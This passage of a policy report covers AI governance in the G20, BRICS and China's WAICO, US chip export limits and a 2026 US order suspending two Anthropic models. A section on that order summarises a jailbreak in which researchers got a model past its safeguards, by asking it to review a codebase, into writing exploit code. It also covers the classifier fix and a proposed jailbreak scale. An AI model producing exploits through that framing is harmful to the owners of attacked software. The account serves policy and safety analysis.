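The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025. A few days earlier, President Trump had announced that South Africa would not receive an invitation to the 2026 summit in Miami. He accused its government of allowing the killing of white South Africans and the seizure of their farms, which it denies. He also complained that South Africa had refused to hand over the presidency to a US embassy representative at the closing ceremony. South Africa had considered the representative too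 junior to receive the presidency from a head of state.

The G20 has no charter or expulsion procedure, so South Africa remained a member. But the host sends the invitations and issues the visas, and South Africa was absent when the leaders' personal representatives first met under the American presidency, in Washington that December. Its government said it would take a break and resume its work when Britain took the chair. Of the five countries' absences described so far, this is the clearest exclusion, and neither of Trump's reasons concerned AI.

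Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted the G20 to concentrate on economic growth and drop much of what earlier chairs had added. He set out three priorities for the G20 in 2026: lighter regulation, affordable energy with secure supply chains, and new technology, which included AI as a source of growth. South Africa had focused mainly on the AI gap between countries, which it wanted aid and investment to close. The administration scheduled the leaders' summit for 14 and 15 December.

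AI for Africa can continue without the G20 because it never had a G20 budget. The African Union, a full member of the group since 2023, can pursue it with UNESCO and private funders. But follow-up within the G20 has suffered. The previous, current and next chairs normally work together as a "troika", which lets a government protect what it started after its year ends. South Africa should have been in the troika with the United States and Britain in 2026. Because it was outside the meetings, it could not press other governments for money or ask them to review the initiative's progress.

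### Britain's plan for 2027

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 when it chairs the group in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), an article on the Paris meeting that President Macron hosted in November. Britain already coordinates the network of testing institutes. The five large developing economies belong to the G20 but not to that network. If Britain invites South Africa back, the G20 could for the first time give all five a say over standards for advanced AI alongside the governments that already test it.

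Much depends on when India and Brazil see a draft. If the network's members write the standards first and then ask the G20 to endorse them, India and Brazil will be accepting rules that others wrote. They may suspect that the rules favour established companies, since Google can afford a test that costs millions more easily than a startup in Bangalore can. American agreement is also uncertain. The United States has rejected global governance of AI but has signed voluntary texts, so it is more likely to accept a voluntary method for measuring models than a requirement to use one.

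### The BRICS statement of July 2025

BRICS texts show what the five countries can agree on when no Western government has to sign. BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on global AI governance at their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, which Brazil chaired. D'Auria, in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, quotes Lula's warning there that AI must not become a "tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires". Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, which are BRICS partners but not members, also endorsed the statement, according to D'Auria's account of the summit's close.

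The leaders put the UN at the centre of AI governance. They argued that the growing number of separate initiatives could worsen inequalities between countries and make governance less legitimate. They wanted to avoid fragmentation and duplication "at all costs", and promised to support the UN's planned scientific panel and Global Dialogue. But they defended every country's right to write its own AI rules, as India did again in the General Assembly in 2026.

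The leaders declared that all countries have the right to develop AI as well as to use it. They called for cooperation to ease access to "AI technology and critical components" and to remove financial barriers to research. The critical components presumably include advanced chips. Access to these chips matters to China, which faces American export controls, and to Brazil and South Africa, which have to import nearly all the chips they use. The leaders looked to development banks and domestic measures to reduce gaps in infrastructure, but did not specify an amount of funding.

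They encouraged open-source development because it helps countries build their own capacity and lets researchers inspect and audit systems. As the UN's scientific panel later did, they favoured small, specialised open models that need less computing power, but they did not mention that open release also makes misuse easier.

The passages on data and intellectual property are more protective. The leaders wanted developing countries to have fair access to good data, within the limits of privacy law, intellectual property and national security. They also wanted copyright protection against unauthorised use by AI, payment for rights holders, and transparency about what goes into a model and what comes out. A Brazilian newspaper or musician would benefit when a foreign company trains on their work. A Brazilian startup building a Portuguese-language model would also have to pay, with far less money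 than Google or OpenAI. The leaders called for "balance" between owners' rights and the public interest, including the transfer of technology, but left each country to decide how to achieve it.

The leaders also wanted governments and specialised UN agencies to help write standards, and warned against using standards to keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market.

### What the statement says about safety

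The statement's safety section applies only to non-military AI. In it, the leaders agreed to address "both immediate and long-term risks", but "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", so each government decides what the promise requires. They wanted developers to design systems so that people can detect and prevent fraud, cyberattacks and other misuse, and they wanted humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight".

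Elsewhere they asked for independent audits to detect discriminatory bias and for tools to flag disinformation quickly. They worried about threats to jobs and workers' dignity, AI's use of energy and water, and models that appropriate or misrepresent cultural heritage. They also feared that relying too heavily on AI could weaken people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

The BRICS approach is clearest in the statement's passage on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental work. The leaders called for ethical research and responsible use, and warned that AGI in the hands of "a few actors" could deepen inequality and create new forms of dependence. The statement does not discuss the possibility that nobody could control such a system, whoever owned it. It also does not mention biological weapons, tests of dangerous capabilities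 or thresholds for delaying a release.

### What India's chairmanship added

In September 2025, BRICS ministers issued a joint media statement repeating their commitment to implementing the earlier statement (BRICS, 2025). The foreign ministers met in New Delhi in May 2026, under India's chairmanship. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports that they called for international cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, and made cybersecurity another priority.

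The leaders adopted their own declaration on 12 September. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (朱, 2026), a summary for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, mentions AI only once, for its "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. AI shared the agenda with many other subjects. India's year as chair included over 400 meetings in thirty cities, according to the declaration's text in El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026).

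Other BRICS bodies also focused on access. The group's science academies warned that a few countries and companies hold most AI capability, which widens the digital divide (INSA, *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026*, 2026). In October, representatives of the members' parliaments backed equitable access for the Global South (IANS, *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI*, 2026), which the leaders had demanded fifteen months earlier.

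South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, went much further at the New Delhi summit on 13 September. In *Statement by His Excellency President Cyril Ramaphosa*, he said governments should listen to the warnings of the companies building the most powerful systems. The dangers he listed were help with biological weapons, advanced cyber operations, mass surveillance and, eventually, systems that people may find hard to control. He agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI companies should face external checks, audits and government authority, as airlines, drug makers and banks do.

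Ramaphosa proposed that BRICS set up an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. He also wanted mandatory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that strengthen as capabilities grow, and investment in developing countries' own AI capacity. The leaders had adopted their declaration the day before, so the proposal had no effect on it. Still, it is the most complete attempt by any of the five to combine access to AI with control of its risks. The proposal came from South Africa, which Washington had kept out of the G20 and which had not signed the AI summit's declaration in February.

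### Is dependence a safety risk?

BRICS governments have a reasonable case for treating dependence on foreign AI as a danger, since a foreign supplier can cut off a model that a hospital relies on. *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective* (Jiang, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, treats the group's wish to escape technological constraints and "rule monopolies" as a security issue. Jiang argues that rich countries turn their own regulations into international ones through their large markets and multinational companies. For example, a company may follow European rules everywhere because it needs its European customers.

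Bias and disinformation are also safety problems, and the governments of Brazil or Indonesia may have to deal with them long before an AI system helps anyone build a weapon. BRICS does consider risk, even though its list of risks differs from the one at the Bletchley Park summit.

However, a country that becomes more independent still faces the other risks. If India trains its own powerful model, no foreign company can switch it off, but a fraudster can still misuse it and its developers can still lose control of it. If more countries had such models, safeguards would have to work in more places. Measures to reduce dependence help with safety only if they also train people who can test a model and set up authorities that can act on the results.

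The group also has a political reason for its choice of risks. A warning about foreign monopolies places no burden on BRICS governments, while a testing requirement would apply to Chinese and Russian developers. According to Jiang's report, members differ in their regulation, their reliance on Western technology and their ideas of digital sovereignty. They can all support wider access without settling those differences, but an inspection system would force them to decide who may examine whose models.

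Ramaphosa's mechanism could avoid part of that problem by starting with open-weight models, which can be tested without the developer's permission. BRICS institutes could test the Chinese models that many developing countries already use, and could do so in Portuguese, Indonesian and isiZulu, which the existing network's multilingual exercises left out. Testing unreleased models would be much harder, because China would have to let other members examine its companies' work before launch. China chairs BRICS in 2027, so it will have the most influence over whether the proposal gets onto the agenda. It may prefer to direct such cooperation to its new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

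## China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, mainly to help developing countries build and use AI. Twenty-nine countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and China, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Nine more had joined by November, but India did not sign.

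WAICO is not yet fully operational, so it can be judged only on its agreement, its membership and the offers China made at the launch.

### From an initiative to a treaty

President Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. China (2025) later submitted the text to a UN commission on science and technology. It calls on governments to give development and security equal weight and to build their rules through dialogue. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, traces two of WAICO's ideas to this initiative. One is that each state decides for itself how to use AI, and the other is that AI should be a global public good under the UN.

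Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, China was then offering training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. Xi repeated the proposal at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. In June 2026 China announced that it was speeding up preparations and welcomed all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

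Before the signing, no government had formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The drafting was also private. Hárs (2026), a Hungarian scholar of international law, notes in the commentary *WAICO emerges* that China had circulated the agreement among the governments it invited to join first, and that the public still could not read it on 18 July. The UN's talks on its panel and dialogue were slower, but every member state could take part in them.

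### Who signed

SESEC lists 37 countries. The last eight signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
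| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| The Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe and Russia | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the total was 38, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries account for nearly half the world's territory and population. By ordinary population figures, they have about two-fifths of the world's people, and China alone accounts for more than 40% of that total. Brazil, Indonesia and Russia are the other large economies on the list. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia and all European Union members are absent.

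Kenya is the only country that belongs to both WAICO and the international network of testing institutes. Hárs suggests that Kenya and Ethiopia had little choice about signing because they owe China so much for infrastructure. He offers no evidence of pressure. The testing network includes Britain and the United States, which suggests a simpler explanation, that Kenya's government accepts help with AI from whoever offers it.

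South Africa signed the agreement in July but is missing from February's New Delhi declaration. Its science minister, Blade Nzimande, went to Shanghai to sign, addressed the conference and met his Chinese counterpart, according to BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026). A government that could do this could probably have endorsed the declaration too, so a lack of staff or money is not a convincing reason for its absence.

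### What the members agreed to

The agreement sets up WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, members want AI to develop "in a beneficial, safe and fair direction". China describes WAICO as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. Governments also run the Global Partnership on AI, but through the OECD and without a treaty of its own.

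WAICO has two main organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can create working groups and subsidiary bodies. It can also admit non-member states and other international organisations as observers, so an Indian or British official could follow the work as an observer if the Council agreed. Any state can join, and members do not need to have a testing institute or share political values.

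SESEC lists three priorities for this work:

- **Capacity building:** policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research.
- **Matching supply and demand:** connecting countries that want to use AI in their industries with those that can supply it, and building open-source projects together.
- **Support for the UN:** helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals.

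The second priority is partly commercial. A ministry in Zambia that wants an AI system for its mines or hospitals would find a supplier through WAICO, and China has far more to sell than any other member.

Much less is public about votes and money. SESEC describes the organs but gives no voting rule, budget or number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect. The voting rule and budget will determine how far China controls the organisation. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded, votes depend largely on members' financial shares. China holds about a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions. If each WAICO member had one vote, Brazil and Lesotho together could outvote China. But if China paid most of the budget, it could still decline to fund projects it disliked.

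China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes reports that China was the first of the 38 to approve it, so Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa had signed but not yet completed their own approval. In Brazil and South Africa, parliament normally has to consent before a treaty binds the country.

### Safety in the agreement and at the conference

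According to SESEC, the members undertake to reduce risks while "promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". The aim of capacity building is for developing countries to "benefit equally from the new wave of AI". Of these two aims, only capacity building has a work programme. None of the three priorities is to test models, collect incident reports or agree on limits for dangerous capabilities, but WAICO could still do such work because its Council can create a working group on any of these tasks.

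China was more specific about risk at the conference that opened the day after the signing. The Chair's Statement, which BRICS Africa Channel reproduces in full, warns that advances in frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. It calls on the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and to deploy frontier models safely. It says that AI agents should have clear limits on what they may decide, and that people should be able to trace what the agents did. It also proposes global crisis-management arrangements to deal with terrorists and criminal groups that misuse AI. Xi's speech referred to measures "to forestall loss of control".

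This goes well beyond the 2025 BRICS statement, but a chair's statement is the host's account of a meeting and binds nobody, including WAICO's members. Xi also urged governments to oppose "over stretching the national security concept" in AI, which commentators widely took as an objection to American export controls. He was asking for both stronger safeguards and fewer trade restrictions, which are compatible unless the restrictions themselves serve as safeguards.

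Specialists in Shanghai could do the technical work. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, launched a new version of its platform for monitoring frontier risks at the same conference. In August, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A WAICO working group could run similar tests in Indonesian or Portuguese. If the group started with open-weight models, any member could take part.

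### What China has offered

Xi announced three kinds of help in his speech. The fourth row of the table, open-weight models, is something Chinese companies already provide.

| Offer | For whom | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years | Developing countries | Announced in July 2026 |
| AI application cooperation centres | ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, BRICS, and regional groups in Latin America and Central Asia | Announced in July 2026; some of the plans are older |
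| MAZU, a weather-warning system that uses AI | 30 countries | Announced in July 2026 |
| Open-weight models | Anyone | Available now from Chinese companies |

Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the 1,000 training places offered each year would give each country seven or eight. A small ministry could use those places to build a competent testing team within two years, if the courses taught testing. It would gain much less if most of the places were for short seminars on using Chinese products.

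At least two of the cooperation centres had been proposed earlier. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* shows that a China-BRICS centre for AI had been named by August 2024, when the Chinese and Russian premiers backed wider cooperation through it. A plan for China-Africa digital cooperation from the same period also called for an AI centre.

Open-weight models are the most valuable item on offer, and countries can use them whether or not they join WAICO. A university in Nairobi or New Delhi, for example, could start using one immediately. China's own figures, cited by the Indian military think tank CLAWS, put downloads of Chinese open-source models at more than 10 billion.

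This supply depends on companies, however. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from CEIAS, a Slovak institute of Asian studies, the economist Alicia García Herrero points out that developers cannot charge much for a model that anyone can copy. Competition makes their profits so low that they may lack the money to keep up. The Chinese government could also restrict releases. It introduced new export controls on AI in October 2026, though Concordia AI described these as "not the end of open weight". The published descriptions of WAICO mention no obligation for China or its companies to keep supplying members.

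None of the four offers includes chips or data centres. American controls limit China's own supply of advanced chips, so it has few to spare and has concentrated on help that requires little hardware. This help suits a country that mainly needs trained staff or a working model, but it does little for India or Brazil, which want enough computing power to train their own models.

### An answer to the Global South?

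Xi called the founding of WAICO "a major move by China to answer the call of the Global South". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN Secretary-General attended the signing and described WAICO as a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, but Hárs points out that he did not endorse it.

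The case for this view rests on the shortcomings of the alternatives. The UN's proposed fund has no money, the New Delhi charter on access has no budget, and the American programmes finance purchases from American suppliers. CLAWS adds that the G7 and the OECD base membership on shared democratic values, whereas WAICO accepts any state and talks about training and development. An Asian diplomat quoted by TNW said China had already been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia by building AI capacity there. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, who is sceptical of WAICO, thinks that frequent changes in American rules on foreign access to models make China look like the steadier partner.

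Few other governments have offered so many countries a specific number of training places. But China could have made all these offers without a new organisation, and none is reserved for WAICO's members. Governments that joined were hoping for future benefits, such as a say in how China designs its courses or earlier access to new projects.

### What the critics object to

Blablová describes WAICO as "an institutionalized container" for work that China already does with individual countries. The history of the BRICS and African centres supports this description. Combining existing programmes in one organization may still help, since a small country could then negotiate alongside others and compare what each was getting. To make that comparison, it would need to see the terms of the other members' deals, and no published account of the agreement mentions a promise of such access.

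A second criticism is that the organisation will give China a standing group of supporters at the UN. Thirty-eight countries are about a fifth of the UN's membership, too few to pass a resolution in the General Assembly or to block one that needs a two-thirds majority. They would have more influence as the core of a larger group, and Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 expects China to use them this way. He thinks WAICO can have influence without replacing other forums, because officials who train and agree on standards there will carry Chinese practice into the UN, along with China's belief that states should control information without interference from human rights law. Hárs found no discussion of human rights in the statements about WAICO.

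WAICO's members do not appear to have acted as a disciplined bloc since July. Kazakhstan supported the Finnish-Norwegian Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Two months after South Africa joined WAICO, President Ramaphosa made his BRICS proposal for AI evaluation and incident reporting, which would also apply to Chinese developers. Votes on resolutions that directly criticise China would be a harder test of the members' independence.

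Dependence is a more practical worry. According to CLAWS, it could develop as engineers train on Chinese tools and ministries build their systems on Chinese models, making it expensive to change supplier. Standards would then follow the technology. Open-weight models reduce this dependence because a country can keep running its copy after a dispute with the developer, but it would still rely on China for updates, cloud services and repairs.

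Blablová also argues that WAICO treats safety as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. Xi's warning against a "new historical injustice in AI" and the three work priorities fit that reading. The Chair's Statement does not fit it, because it covers attacks on infrastructure and the behaviour of AI agents. China recognises these risks but has not assigned WAICO any work on them.

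This gap matters because WAICO will help to spread Chinese models, and Blablová cites studies in which some leading ones were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western models. If a hospital in Tanzania adopts such a model through WAICO, it will gain access to AI but expose its patients to weaker safeguards. Blablová thinks WAICO could make AI safer worldwide if it pressed for more rigorous testing of these models. China also has an interest in such testing, since a serious failure abroad would damage its exports.

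WAICO would have little power to enforce its findings. CLAWS cites Elizabeth Gibney's assessment in *Nature* that it is unlikely to govern the industry in any enforceable way. CLAWS also warns of a "split rulebook", in which companies must meet one set of standards in China's circle and another in the West. For now, WAICO has no standards that could cause such a split.

### Why Brazil signed

Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026), which relays a report from Agência Brasil China, links Brazil's signature to its closer ties with China. The two countries have been discussing cloud computing, semiconductors, critical minerals and digital infrastructure. The article does not quote a Brazilian official on why the government joined, so the link is the reporters' inference.

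The agreement also fits what Brazil had sought elsewhere. One of WAICO's three priorities is support for the UN, which President Lula could not get into the New Delhi declaration. WAICO's emphasis on access and open source matches the BRICS statement that Brazil drafted as chair in 2025. This evidence is also circumstantial, but it comes from positions that the Brazilian government took in public.

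Brazil gave up little by signing. It remains a member of the Global Partnership on AI, and SESEC considers WAICO a counterpart to that partnership aimed at developing countries. Indonesia seems to have signed mainly for economic reasons, since it sent its coordinating minister for economic affairs to the signing.

### Why India did not

WAICO was open to every state, and China publicly invited all parties to join, so India almost certainly stayed out by choice. The explanations for its absence come from commentators and are not based on statements by the Indian government.

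Hárs gives two explanations for India's decision not to join WAICO. The first is that Pakistan was joining, after relying heavily on Chinese weapons in its last armed clash with India. Relations with both neighbours surely affected the decision, but Pakistan's membership cannot be a sufficient reason, because India belongs to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank alongside Pakistan and China. The second is that India takes European regulation as its model, which would fit poorly with WAICO. This is less persuasive, because India relied on voluntary measures at its own AI summit, and Brazil signed although its Senate had passed an AI bill close to the European approach.

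The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion article, suggests security concerns and India's alignments with other countries as possible reasons for India's absence. It also warns that India may lose influence over international AI rules by staying out while many of its BRICS partners join. But Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, also BRICS members, are missing from SESEC's list too.

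Rivalry for leadership may explain India's decision not to join better than any of these reasons. India presents itself as a voice of the Global South on AI and had launched its own repositories and testing commons five months before the signing. Joining would have helped China build a competing institution in Shanghai. India would also have gained little, because its developers can download Chinese models without membership and WAICO has no chips to offer. India depends largely on American companies for chips, and it had already joined the American-led Pax Silica coalition.

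## American export controls and supply-chain alliances

The United States can change other countries' access to AI without anyone else's agreement, because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and build many of its leading models. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on how many chips most countries could buy, and dropped them four months later. In June 2026 it barred every foreign national from using two of Anthropic's models, then lifted the ban after 18 days. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a coalition for protecting AI supply chains that includes India but not Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa or China.

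### The 2025 limits on chips

The Commerce Department issued its AI diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea | Very few limits |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa | A national cap, with exemptions |
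| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia and others | A licence, which officials would normally refuse |

The department capped each middle-group country's chip imports from 2025 to 2027 at a combined 790 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's rating on this measure is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its rating is about 15,800. The cap therefore allowed roughly 50,000 H100s, or about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which are more than twice as powerful.

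Several exemptions loosened the cap, but all except the one for small orders came with American conditions. A buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year, enough for almost any university, without counting against its country's cap. Large American cloud companies could qualify to build data centres outside the cap if they kept no more than 7% of their computing power in any one middle-group country. A local company that met American security standards could apply for its own allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100s by 2027. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its national cap.

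### India's public pool under the cap

A comparison with India's public pool of subsidised chips shows how restrictive the cap would have been. The cap was set in terms of performance, but India reports the number of chips, so the table treats every chip in the pool as an H100.

| Size of India's public pool | Performance rating | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 chips (earlier count) | 284 million | 36% |
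| 38,000 chips (February 2026) | 600 million | 76% |
| 100,000 chips (target for the end of 2026) | 1,580 million | 200% |

With a security agreement, India's cap would have been 1,580 million, just enough for the government's target. The real pool mixes several kinds of chip, so these shares are probably too high. If all 38,000 chips were older Nvidia A100s, for example, they would have used only 24% of the cap that applied without an agreement.

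But the cap also covered private buyers. Fifty thousand H100s cost about $1.5 billion, a small part of the $110 billion that Reliance Industries alone has pledged to spend on AI. Reliance would soon have needed either American approval as a vetted company or a partnership with an American cloud company.

### The chip rules after the repeal

The cap never blocked a sale. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The administration objected, among other things, that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

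The controls from 2022 and 2023 stayed in force. As of early 2026, exporters need a licence to send the most advanced chips to China, other arms-embargoed countries and several dozen more, many of them in the Middle East and Central Asia. India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are not on that list, so exporters can supply most buyers there without a licence or a national limit. They still need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, even for a data centre in Brazil. In January 2026 the department began to consider applications to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, having previously presumed that it would refuse them.

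Price and supply therefore limited chip purchases in the other four countries more than American law did. But the Commerce Department can rewrite these rules without a vote in Congress. In the first five months of 2025 it assigned the four countries a cap and then withdrew it, and they had no say in either decision.

### The June 2026 cut-off, day by day

The diffusion rule would also have required a licence to send copies of the most powerful closed models abroad, but foreigners could still have used them over the internet. The order of June 2026 stopped such access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

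Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to customers worldwide. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of vetted organisations could use it, for defensive security work.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

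The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time. So it cut off access to both models that day for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that by Saturday a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. By Sunday David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, had publicly explained the administration's position. He said that the controls were meant to make Anthropic fix a jailbreak and that the company had refused to do so, according to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI.

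Over the next week the company and the administration negotiated while the models stayed offline. The technology website Tech Jack Solutions (2026) records open letters from researchers who wanted the models back. On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives from both parties demanded the legal justification for the order.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own services, and soon after on the large cloud platforms. Customers had used Fable 5 for three days before the order and then went without it for almost three weeks.

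### The jailbreak behind the order

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic accepted these facts but thought them minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. If the results are right, however, the order did not keep this particular ability from foreign attackers, who could get it from a Chinese company.

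The case for acting quickly does not depend on that one example. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. An official who learned of a gap in those safeguards could not know at first how much more it might let through.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so Fable 5 was somewhat more restricted when it returned in July. Anthropic adds that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong.

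The government also obtained promises about future models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government. The company's own list also includes giving designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, telling officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supplying computing power for government research.

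These commitments strengthened only one government's oversight of a frontier developer. India and Indonesia got no early access and no channel for warnings. They also had no say in whether the repair was good enough, although their citizens had lost access to the model too.

One proposal from the affair could be more useful to them. Anthropic is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions:

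- How much does the technique add to what an attacker can already do with other tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much skill and effort does an attack take?
- How easily can someone find the technique?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first question. A published scale like this would give foreign governments some idea of when to expect a cut-off, if the US government also used it.

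### What users abroad lost

Most foreign users probably lost little in those weeks. Three days is too short to build a public service on a new model, and these users could go back to Opus 4.8. Companies whose software automatically switches to the latest Claude model were more exposed. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to trace every tool that might send a request to the banned models. It also warned that the controls could apply when a foreign employee in the United States used one of these tools, even indirectly.

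Export controls that bar foreign nationals from using a model are hardest on companies with staff in many countries. Through a partnership with Anthropic, the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services is providing Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. Under an order in June, Americans and foreigners both lost access to the new models because Anthropic could not tell them apart. If developers learn to verify nationality, a similar order could cut off a company's Indian staff while their American colleagues keep access. The developer would also lose fewer American customers, so the government would meet less resistance at home.

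### India's protest and the American answer

The first reactions in India were about independence. On 13 June Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament from the ruling party, complained that the United States had cut off "every foreign national on earth, overnight, without notice". Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026) reports that he saw no alternative to India building its own AI. According to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (2026), the government had begun work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure.

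India raised the matter with American officials at the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington on 25 June, while both models were still suspended. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, led the delegation. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (ANI, 2026) quotes his objection that India could not use such technology if it faced "abrupt cutoffs". He said the Americans had explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue".

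Krishnan told the South China Morning Post about a firmer promise. He said that US officials had mentioned that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off", and added, "I think that was an assurance" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*).

The US government did not confirm this publicly at the time. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, told ANI that the talks were too sensitive to discuss in public. In the fullest version of his remarks, in *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026), he promised "a gradual measured approach to how we release Anthropic's models" and said he wanted releases to be safe for the United States, India and other trusted partners. He neither repeated nor denied the assurance that Krishnan had reported, which therefore rests on one Indian official's account of a conversation.

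Even if Krishnan's account is exact, the promise protects only the access that India already has and does not oblige the United States to provide the next model. Krishnan also told the South China Morning Post that American officials were considering an internal review of models before release. Such a review would reduce the need for sudden cut-offs, because the government would raise its objections earlier. India might then wait longer for new models without the United States breaking its promise.

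The phrase "trusted partners" also lets the United States decide who qualifies. India had belonged to Pax Silica for almost four months when the order came, but its membership made no difference.

### Access chosen by the developer: Project Glasswing

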